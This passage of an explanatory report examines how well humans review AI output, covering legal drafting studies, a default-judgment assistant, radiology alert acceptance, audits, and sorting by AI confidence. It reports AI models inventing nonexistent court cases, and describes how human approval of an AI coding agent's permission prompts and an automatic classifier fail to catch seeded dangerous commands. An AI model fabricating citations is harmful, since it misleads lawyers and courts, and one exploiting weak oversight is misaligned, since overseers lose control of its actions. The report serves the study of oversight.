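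Earlier in the session, half the students had used AI to summarise the law from five sources. Their summaries were 50% to 70% better than the other students', and they later wrote better memos without AI. Schwarcz believes the AI helped them understand the law. However, Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that students could consult their summaries while writing, so the AI group may just have had better notes. The advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the summaries, which fits either explanation. Early AI use did not lower scores on a closed-book quiz, which was a better test of understanding.

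### Highlights that saved time and summaries that did not

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, studied reading rather than drafting. In their 2022 experiment, 206 students from nine US law schools answered questions about three complaints. The researchers randomly gave them an AI's one-sentence summary of each complaint, AI highlights in the complaint's text, both, or neither. The highlights were darker on words that more strongly influenced the AI's summary.

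Students with only the highlights finished in 941 seconds on average, 30% less time than the 1,338 seconds students took without AI. Summaries alone saved no time, and students who had both were slower than those with only the highlights. This is probably partly because many questions were about details, such as the state in which a company had an address, that a one-sentence summary leaves out and a reader has to find in the text.

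Accuracy was 85% to 88% in all four groups. Nielsen and colleagues call the highest and lowest groups statistically equivalent, but their test could rule out only differences larger than about 7 percentage points. They scored the factual answers against a key and assessed the students' written opinions of each case with automatic measures of effort, such as length and reading level. Those measures don't show whether the legal reasoning was sound.

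The study had no AI-alone arm. It also used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary ready to publish, so it can't show whether students would notice a bad summary.

### AI recommendations for default judgments

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court to rule in their favor by default. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 of these requests a year in debt collection cases. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

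*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted a request for default judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

They then built an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that checks seven requirements, such as whether the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment. It marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites passages that the reviewer can open in the case file.

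In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and up to 10 minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the assistant's recommendations, and collected 204 case evaluations from each group. With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The time per requirement fell by 25.9%, from about 49 to 37 seconds.

The researchers also scored the assistant alone, so this study has all three scores. The table gives accuracy on four of the seven requirements, with the number of errors in brackets. The error counts and the last row were calculated from the paper's figures.

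| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% (45) | 87% (27) | 88% (24) | 1.17 |
| Debtor's address | 85% (31) | 89% (23) | 92% (16) | 1.88 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% (10) | 96% (8) | 98% (4) | 3.00 |
| Request consistent with complaint | 90% (20) | 93% (14) | 91% (19) | 0.17 |
| All seven requirements | 88% (167) | 93% (106) | 94% (91) | 1.25 |

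Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. But in total they made only 15 fewer errors in 1,428 decisions, a difference of about one percentage point, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that it was statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence of synergy, though it is good evidence of augmentation.

### The amplification multiplier

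The last column of the table is a measure that Worledge and colleagues call amplification:

amplification = (T − H) / |DA − H|

T is the accuracy of students with the assistant (the team), H is the accuracy of students alone, and DA is the accuracy of the assistant alone. When the assistant is more accurate than the students, as it was on every requirement here, a value of 1 means the team only matched the assistant, and a value above 1 means the team beat it.

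The multiplier becomes misleading when the assistant and the students are almost equally accurate, because it divides by the difference between them, which is then close to zero. The most impressive value, 3.00, is for agreement to the debt. The team made 6 fewer errors than the students alone, and the assistant made 2 fewer than the students, so the multiplier is 6 divided by 2. If the assistant had made one more error, the multiplier would have been 6, and with two more it would have been undefined. The team made only 4 fewer errors than the assistant in 204 evaluations.

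The measure is also hard to interpret when people are better than the AI. If people alone are right 90% of the time, the AI alone 80% and the team 95%, amplification is only 0.5, although the team beat both. The team's lead over the better of the two, in percentage points, is easier to understand and has neither problem.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

The reference standard contained only 89 unmet requirements in the 1,428 decisions. A reviewer who marked everything "satisfied" without opening a file would therefore have made 89 errors, slightly fewer than the students with the assistant. The paper's precision and recall figures make it possible to separate missed defects from false alarms:

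| | Defects missed, out of 89 | False alarms, out of 1,339 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 22 | 145 | 167 |
| Students with the assistant | 14 | 77 | 91 |
| Marking everything "satisfied" | 89 | 0 | 89 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. A false alarm wastes a plaintiff's time, while a missed defect can cost a debtor part of their wages, so a court would probably want to count missed defects more heavily. If a missed defect counts even 5% more than a false alarm, students with the assistant do better than automatic approval. The paper doesn't split the assistant's own errors into false alarms and missed defects, so readers can't tell whether the team would still beat the assistant on a weighted score.

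The website also marked any requirement as "satisfied" if the student ran out of time. That answer was right about 94% of the time, so running out of time would usually have helped a student's accuracy. It could also have made students look more discerning, because the automatic answer counted as a correction if the assistant had wrongly flagged the requirement. The paper doesn't report how many answers were automatic.

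Three law student research assistants set the reference standard. They checked each case separately, spending about 14 minutes on it, and the majority answer counted as correct. Their review was much more careful than the court's own, but the students agreed only 88% of the time on the last payment date. The team's lead over the assistant on that requirement was 1.5 points, so a few wrong labels could have produced that lead or hidden a larger one.

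The number of students in the comparison is also unclear. Thirty-three students per arm reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 396 evaluations, not 204, the number 17 students would produce. The analysis treats the evaluations as independent. The accuracy gain would still be statistically significant if each student reviewed 12 cases and evaluations by the same student were slightly correlated, as assumed in earlier examples (r = 0.05).

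### How the study counted over-reliance

Worledge and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation in a case that an unassisted student got right. This differs from the definition used earlier because the two students are different people. Suppose students get 60% of difficult decisions right whether or not they see the assistant's answer. In 100 cases with wrong recommendations, 24 (40% of 60%) would count as over-reliance even though the recommendations had no effect. Comparing how many cases with wrong recommendations each group got right, as the paper's chart does, is safer. Students with the assistant generally did somewhat worse in those cases than students without it.

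Worledge and colleagues report that the students still caught most of the assistant's 106 mistakes. If "most" means at least 54, the students must also have overturned at least 39 right recommendations, because they ended up with only 15 fewer errors than the assistant. Their break rate would then have been about 3% or more, compared with a break-even rate of about 4%.

### Whether the result would carry over to the court

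The court's usual review was worse at catching serious defects than students working without the assistant. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although 6 had defects that should have prevented judgment. Students without the assistant caught 8 of the 11 defects of this kind in their cases, and students with it caught 9. The students had a checklist of requirements and up to 10 minutes per case, while the court had no standard checklist. A court might therefore catch many more serious defects just by introducing a checklist and allowing more time.

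Worledge and colleagues suggest that under a shorter time limit, closer to the court's, the assistant might help reviewers reject more defective cases than they would without it, but might save a smaller share of their time. They also acknowledge that staff might come to trust the assistant too much or too little over months of use, and they are planning a year-long study with the court. In their fairness test, changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender barely affected the assistant's accuracy, but the test didn't cover the decisions of people using the assistant.

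### Invented citations as failures of review

AI models sometimes invent court cases that look real. When a lawyer files a document that cites one, the AI made the error and the lawyer failed to correct it. This is a clear failure of review, because looking up the case would have shown that it doesn't exist.

Courts have responded to AI misuse with sanctions. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, reports that these sanctions reached $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026. A single penalty of $109,700 against an Oregon attorney made up about three quarters of that. In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, admonished a lawyer for a brief that cited non-existent opinions, probably generated by AI. Midwest Frontier AI lists earlier cases, including that of an Iowa attorney who paid a penalty in 2025 after using AI instead of a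 paid legal database.

As of July 2026, Damien Charlotin's database contained more than 1,700 court decisions worldwide that involved material invented by AI, according to Clio. The count shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI. The database also includes cases in which people represented themselves, so some of the filings had no professional reviewer.

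The count also depends on how often courts notice invented cases. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year, 1% contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those. The database gains 50 decisions. The next year, lawyers file 80,000 such briefs, 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts notice three quarters of those. The database gains 300 decisions, six times as many, even though the error rate has halved.

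The database can't provide a fix rate either, because it leaves out every invented case that a lawyer removed before filing. Tests of AI tools alone also can't provide one, because they measure errors before anyone checks the answers. For example, Clio cites research in which leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of difficult questions.

The 2025 trial does provide a denominator, about 254 assignments completed with each tool. Students' finished work contained 11 AI-style fabrications with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent, or about 4.3 and 1.2 per 100 assignments. If the 14 errors were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Clio, which now sells Vincent, says students using it had a rate no higher than students working without AI. A fair evaluation therefore also has to count false citations in unassisted work.

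A court or law firm could estimate its own rate of citation errors by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. Reviewers would need to read the cited cases as well as confirm that they exist. Clio warns that tools which retrieve real sources can still misstate what those sources decided, and that kind of error is harder to spot.

### Why legal quality is hard to score

Two good lawyers can write different contracts for the same client, and experts may reasonably disagree about which is better. Eric Posner, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, says of law exams that "there isn't an objective grade", only a range of reasonable ones. Even with one-sentence summaries, two attorneys in Nielsen and colleagues' study disagreed about whether 33 out of 100 were ready to publish.

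Default judgments are easier to score because an evaluator can find most of the answers in the case file, whereas in the bail trial the judge's decision made some outcomes impossible to observe. Contracts are harder to score because their faults may take years to appear. One of Choi and colleagues' tasks was to draft a contract between a homeowner and a house painter. If a draft doesn't settle who pays when rain ruins fresh paint, a grader may not notice, and the omission matters only if that happens and the two sides disagree.

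Researchers could learn more from real contracts and the disputes that followed, but they can't see most of that work because lawyers have a duty of confidentiality. Nielsen and colleagues give this as a reason for running experiments. Confidentiality also helps explain why the main trials measured students on invented or simplified tasks, and why there is so little evidence on how well experienced lawyers correct AI drafts for real clients.

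## Measuring review in daily use

Once an organisation puts a drafting system into daily use, it loses most of the comparisons described so far. No group of reviewers works without the draft, and most results are not checked against an independent standard. The supplier may change the model at any time, and reviewers' habits change too. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom.

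Using an AI can also change the outcomes used to evaluate it. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the model follow up high-risk patients more closely. If the extra attention keeps patients out of hospital, correct warnings will look like false alarms.

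### What the usual indicators can hide

Most live systems can record how often reviewers accept a draft, how often they override it, how much they edit and how long they take. Good drafts with careful review can produce the same figures as poor drafts with careless review. In this made-up example, two teams each review 1,000 drafts:

| | Good drafts, careful review | Poor drafts, careless review |
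|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 28 | 20 |
| Right drafts rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong drafts that get through | 2 | 80 |

The amount of editing has the same weakness, as the edits to the medicine leaflet showed.

Time spent reviewing is hard to interpret. An expert may need only a minute to check a short, sound draft, but a bored reviewer may spend the same minute just scrolling to the end. Elapsed time is even harder to interpret because it includes waiting. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. Code changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have examined these changes more closely, or the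 changes may have spent longer in a queue.

These figures are still useful as a warning. If the acceptance rate jumps in the week after a model update, someone should find out why. They can only do so if the organisation logs the model version, the reviewer and the type of case with every decision.

### The pulmonary embolism study

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses unusually detailed records of a live system. The AI checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When it detects a possible clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an alert. The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight hospital sites, which introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022. They include the AI's predictions for 53,880 of the scans.

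On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But the number of disagreements was similar for both. Radiologists rejected a positive result in about 940 scans and a negative one in about 850. Because the AI flagged only about 11% of scans, those disagreements make up a much larger share of the positive results.

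In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilised. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking its alerts less closely. The researchers also mention that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid liability for missed clots.

The right rejection rate depends on how many alerts are false, which can vary greatly between hospitals. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) report that one commercial embolism detector had a specificity (the share of patients without a clot that it correctly cleared) of 99.9%, compared with 95.5% in an earlier study.

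Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an embolism and the AI flags 93 of them. At a specificity of 95.5%, it also flags about 40 of the other 900, so 30% of its alerts are false. Radiologists who rejected 30% of alerts could have been right every time. If their rejection rate then fell to 12%, they would be accepting some false alarms. At a specificity of 99.9%, only about 1% of alerts are false, so most of the rejections at the 30% rate would have been mistakes and the fall to 12% would be an improvement.

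The hospital's figures are weak evidence of learning. Before the AI arrived, radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 10.1% of scans. If that was the true rate and the AI found 93% of embolisms, about 12% of its alerts were false, which matches the later rejection rate. But if radiologists had been diagnosing too many embolisms and the true rate was 9%, more than 20% of the alerts were false. Even a matching rate wouldn't show that radiologists were rejecting the right alerts.

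Follow-up scans can't settle the question either. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the radiologist and the AI had disagreed on the first scan. The patient numbers are derived from the paper's percentages and test statistics.

| First scan | Patients rescanned | Both found no clot | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist found a clot |
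|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 48 | 26 | 7 | 15 |
| Only the AI found a clot | 26 | 17 | 8 | 1 |

A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, because treatment may have removed the clot. A clot on the second scan may have formed after the first. Patients who return within a month are also unusual, and the second reading isn't an independent standard because the radiologists again had the AI's result. In eight patients, the radiologist and the AI both later found a clot. That is a good reason to re-examine those patients' first scans, but eight is too few to compare the first year with the second.

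Death rates are weak evidence of the AI's effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, an increase of more than five standard errors. The AI may not have caused this, because the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

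A better test would have experts reread a random sample of AI-positive scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original diagnosis. If radiologists had learned, they would have rejected fewer real embolisms over time. If they had become too deferential, they would have accepted more false alarms, and both changes could have happened together.

### Differences between reviewers

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Part of this spread must be due to chance. A radiologist who reads the median of 5.4 scans a month sees about seven positive results a year. If every such radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each one, about 30% would reject none in a year and about 9% would reject at least three. Managers therefore need several years of data, or a model that allows for small numbers, before they judge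 any individual radiologist.

Women rejected 11.6% of positive results and men 18.0%, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Years of experience made no clear difference.

The researchers also knew how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert's preview image, and they divided the radiologists into four equal groups by this measure. The group that looked at previews least (8% of alerts) and the group that looked most (45%) both rejected about 19% of positive results, while a group in between (26%) rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the lowest and highest groups had similar rates for different reasons, because those who looked least relied on their own judgement and largely ignored the alerts, while those who looked most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it.

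### Withholding drafts from a random sample

An organisation can recover the human-alone score by withholding the draft in a small, random share of cases. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses this for models that predict patients' risk of illness, mainly as a way to get data for retraining. If a high risk score leads a doctor to prescribe statins and the patient stays well, a model retrained on that outcome will underestimate the risk of similar patients. Data from patients whose doctors didn't see a score avoid this problem, and comparing those patients with everyone else shows the scores' effect.

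The choice of cases in which to withhold scores affects both the statistics and the ethics. A random sample of individual patients is the most representative. Withholding scores from whole hospitals gives every patient in a hospital the same care, but care then differs between hospitals, and the sample may be unrepresentative. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients.

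Chislett and colleagues argue that hold-outs can benefit patients as a whole by keeping a model accurate, even though an individual patient may lose something useful. They add that consent doesn't justify exposing someone to serious harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-outs as difficult for models that predict hospital readmission or death, and reviews ways to monitor models using data the live system already produces.

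Withholding a draft letter is often less risky than withholding a warning, because the professional can still write the letter. When a draft might flag something dangerous, reviewers can record their own answer first, then see the draft before anything takes effect. This protects the patient but brings back the problems of a second look.

Suppose a team handles 1,000 cases a month and withholds the AI's draft in 5% of them. If the error rate is 10% without drafts and 6% with them, the team needs about 460 withheld cases, or nine months, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result reflects reviewers' current skills. If using the AI has weakened those skills, reviewers will do worse without it than they did before they started using it, and the AI will look more valuable.

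### Auditing approved drafts

A second reviewer can check a random sample of finished work against the source, without seeing the draft or the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include cases where nobody reported a problem. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) applied this principle to software that looks for unexpected embolisms. Two radiologists independently read 200 scans, made up of the AI's positive results and a random selection of its negative ones, and a third settled disagreements.

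Checking only the cases where the AI and the reviewer disagree takes less work than checking every case. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues ran their AI on 3,316 old scans that radiologists had read without it, and experts re-examined the 95 on which the two disagreed. They found that radiologists had missed 60 embolisms and the AI had missed 23. The comparison is fair because any error they shared would add equally to both totals, but the method doesn't show how many such errors there were. In live use, it misses more errors as reviewers become more deferential, because a reviewer who follows a wrong AI draft turns a disagreement into a shared error, which the audit doesn't check.

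Residual errors are usually rare, so audits need to be fairly large. If 1% of approved drafts are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 95% at n = 299. At ten minutes a case, that is about 50 hours of work. The number needed depends on the question:

| Purpose of the audit | Approved drafts to check |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of including at least one error, if the rate is 1% | 299 |
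| The same, if auditors notice only 60% of errors | About 500 |
| 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% | About 800 |
| Estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point | About 1,500 |

(The third row assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level against a known rate of 1%.)

If an audit of 299 drafts finds no errors, and the auditors catch everything, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. However, a process with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail this test about 78% of the time, because at least one of the 299 drafts would contain an error. A senior reviewer should check every alleged error, since false alarms inflate the measured rate.

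An audit can also test whether the person who approved the work understood it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to build AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design and results without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it until they could. A reviewer can understand a document and still miss an error in it, so a comprehension audit would supplement an accuracy audit.

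### Seeded tests in live work

Seeded errors measure reviewers' vigilance directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This might be sensible, since most commands are safe. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers blocked only 13.6% of the time. They blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

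An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers blocked only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers have with their own projects. The experiment also doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would block. Anthropic published the results when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

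This test could do no harm because it changed only the text of the prompt. A hospital or law firm needs an equally reliable way to keep approved test drafts from reaching a patient's record or a court. Fictitious cases are safer than altered real ones, and they shouldn't delay urgent work. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. If managers punish individual misses, staff will have a reason to focus on spotting tests. If reviewers fix around 60% of errors, a test with 100 seeded errors can estimate that rate to within about 10 percentage points.

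### Tracking later corrections

The easiest check is to count how often someone later has to correct approved work. He et al. did this at a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one didn't rise. Developers also weren't significantly more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

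Over the same period, human review became thinner:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues treat the stable reversal rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A change is reversed only after someone notices a fault, as with addenda to radiology reports, so the rate can stay flat while faults become more common. Fast growth in the number of changes also hides problems, because this month's reversals undo changes made in earlier months, when there were fewer to reverse.

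Corrections are more informative when an organisation investigates each one. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to record how serious each defect found later was, how long it went unnoticed, and how much human and automated review the affected work had received. An organisation could then see whether lightly reviewed work produces more serious defects, although riskier work may also get more review.

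### Choosing which drafts people review

The results of these checks can help an organisation decide where to use its reviewers. For example, it could follow Alex Moehring's suggestion and have people handle only the cases where the AI is less confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI with a search engine judged 50 times whether each sentence was accurate, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer. People judged the sentences without the AI's help, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

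The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The middle column was calculated from the paper's figures:

| Accuracy | 280 low-confidence sentences | 1,638 other sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 92.4% | 87.7% |
| People alone | 71.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| Sorted by confidence | 71.3% | 92.4% | 89.3% |

Sorting beat both people alone and the AI alone, although people judged only 15% of the sentences. It worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on difficult sentences. Neither condition is guaranteed, and Shi and colleagues' automatic rules for choosing between answers generally failed to beat the better of the two. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to report the result, so the gain looks slightly larger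 than it would on new sentences.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people judging the low-confidence sentences could see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusion. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and conclusion helped when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

This experiment compared sorting with people answering every question themselves, not with people reviewing every draft. Sorting gives fewer errors than reviewing everything when the error rate among the unreviewed drafts is below the break-even rate, which is about 3.2% for reviewers who fix 60% of wrong drafts and break 2% of right ones. Jain and colleagues left 1,638 sentences to the AI, which answered about 125 of them (7.6%) wrongly. Such reviewers would have fixed 75 of those answers and broken about 30 right ones, so reviewing everything would have been more accurate. It would also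 have taken about 36 reviews for each error prevented, so sorting would still be the better choice if preventing an error weren't worth that much work.

Sorting also concentrates the remaining errors in the answers that people never see, which contained about three quarters of them in the version with 91.3% accuracy. An organisation that sorts its drafts therefore needs to keep auditing a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

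The best arrangement can change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of people, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sorting still beat both parties, but the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An organisation should therefore remeasure the error rates and reset the threshold after a model update, and at regular intervals even if the model stays the same.
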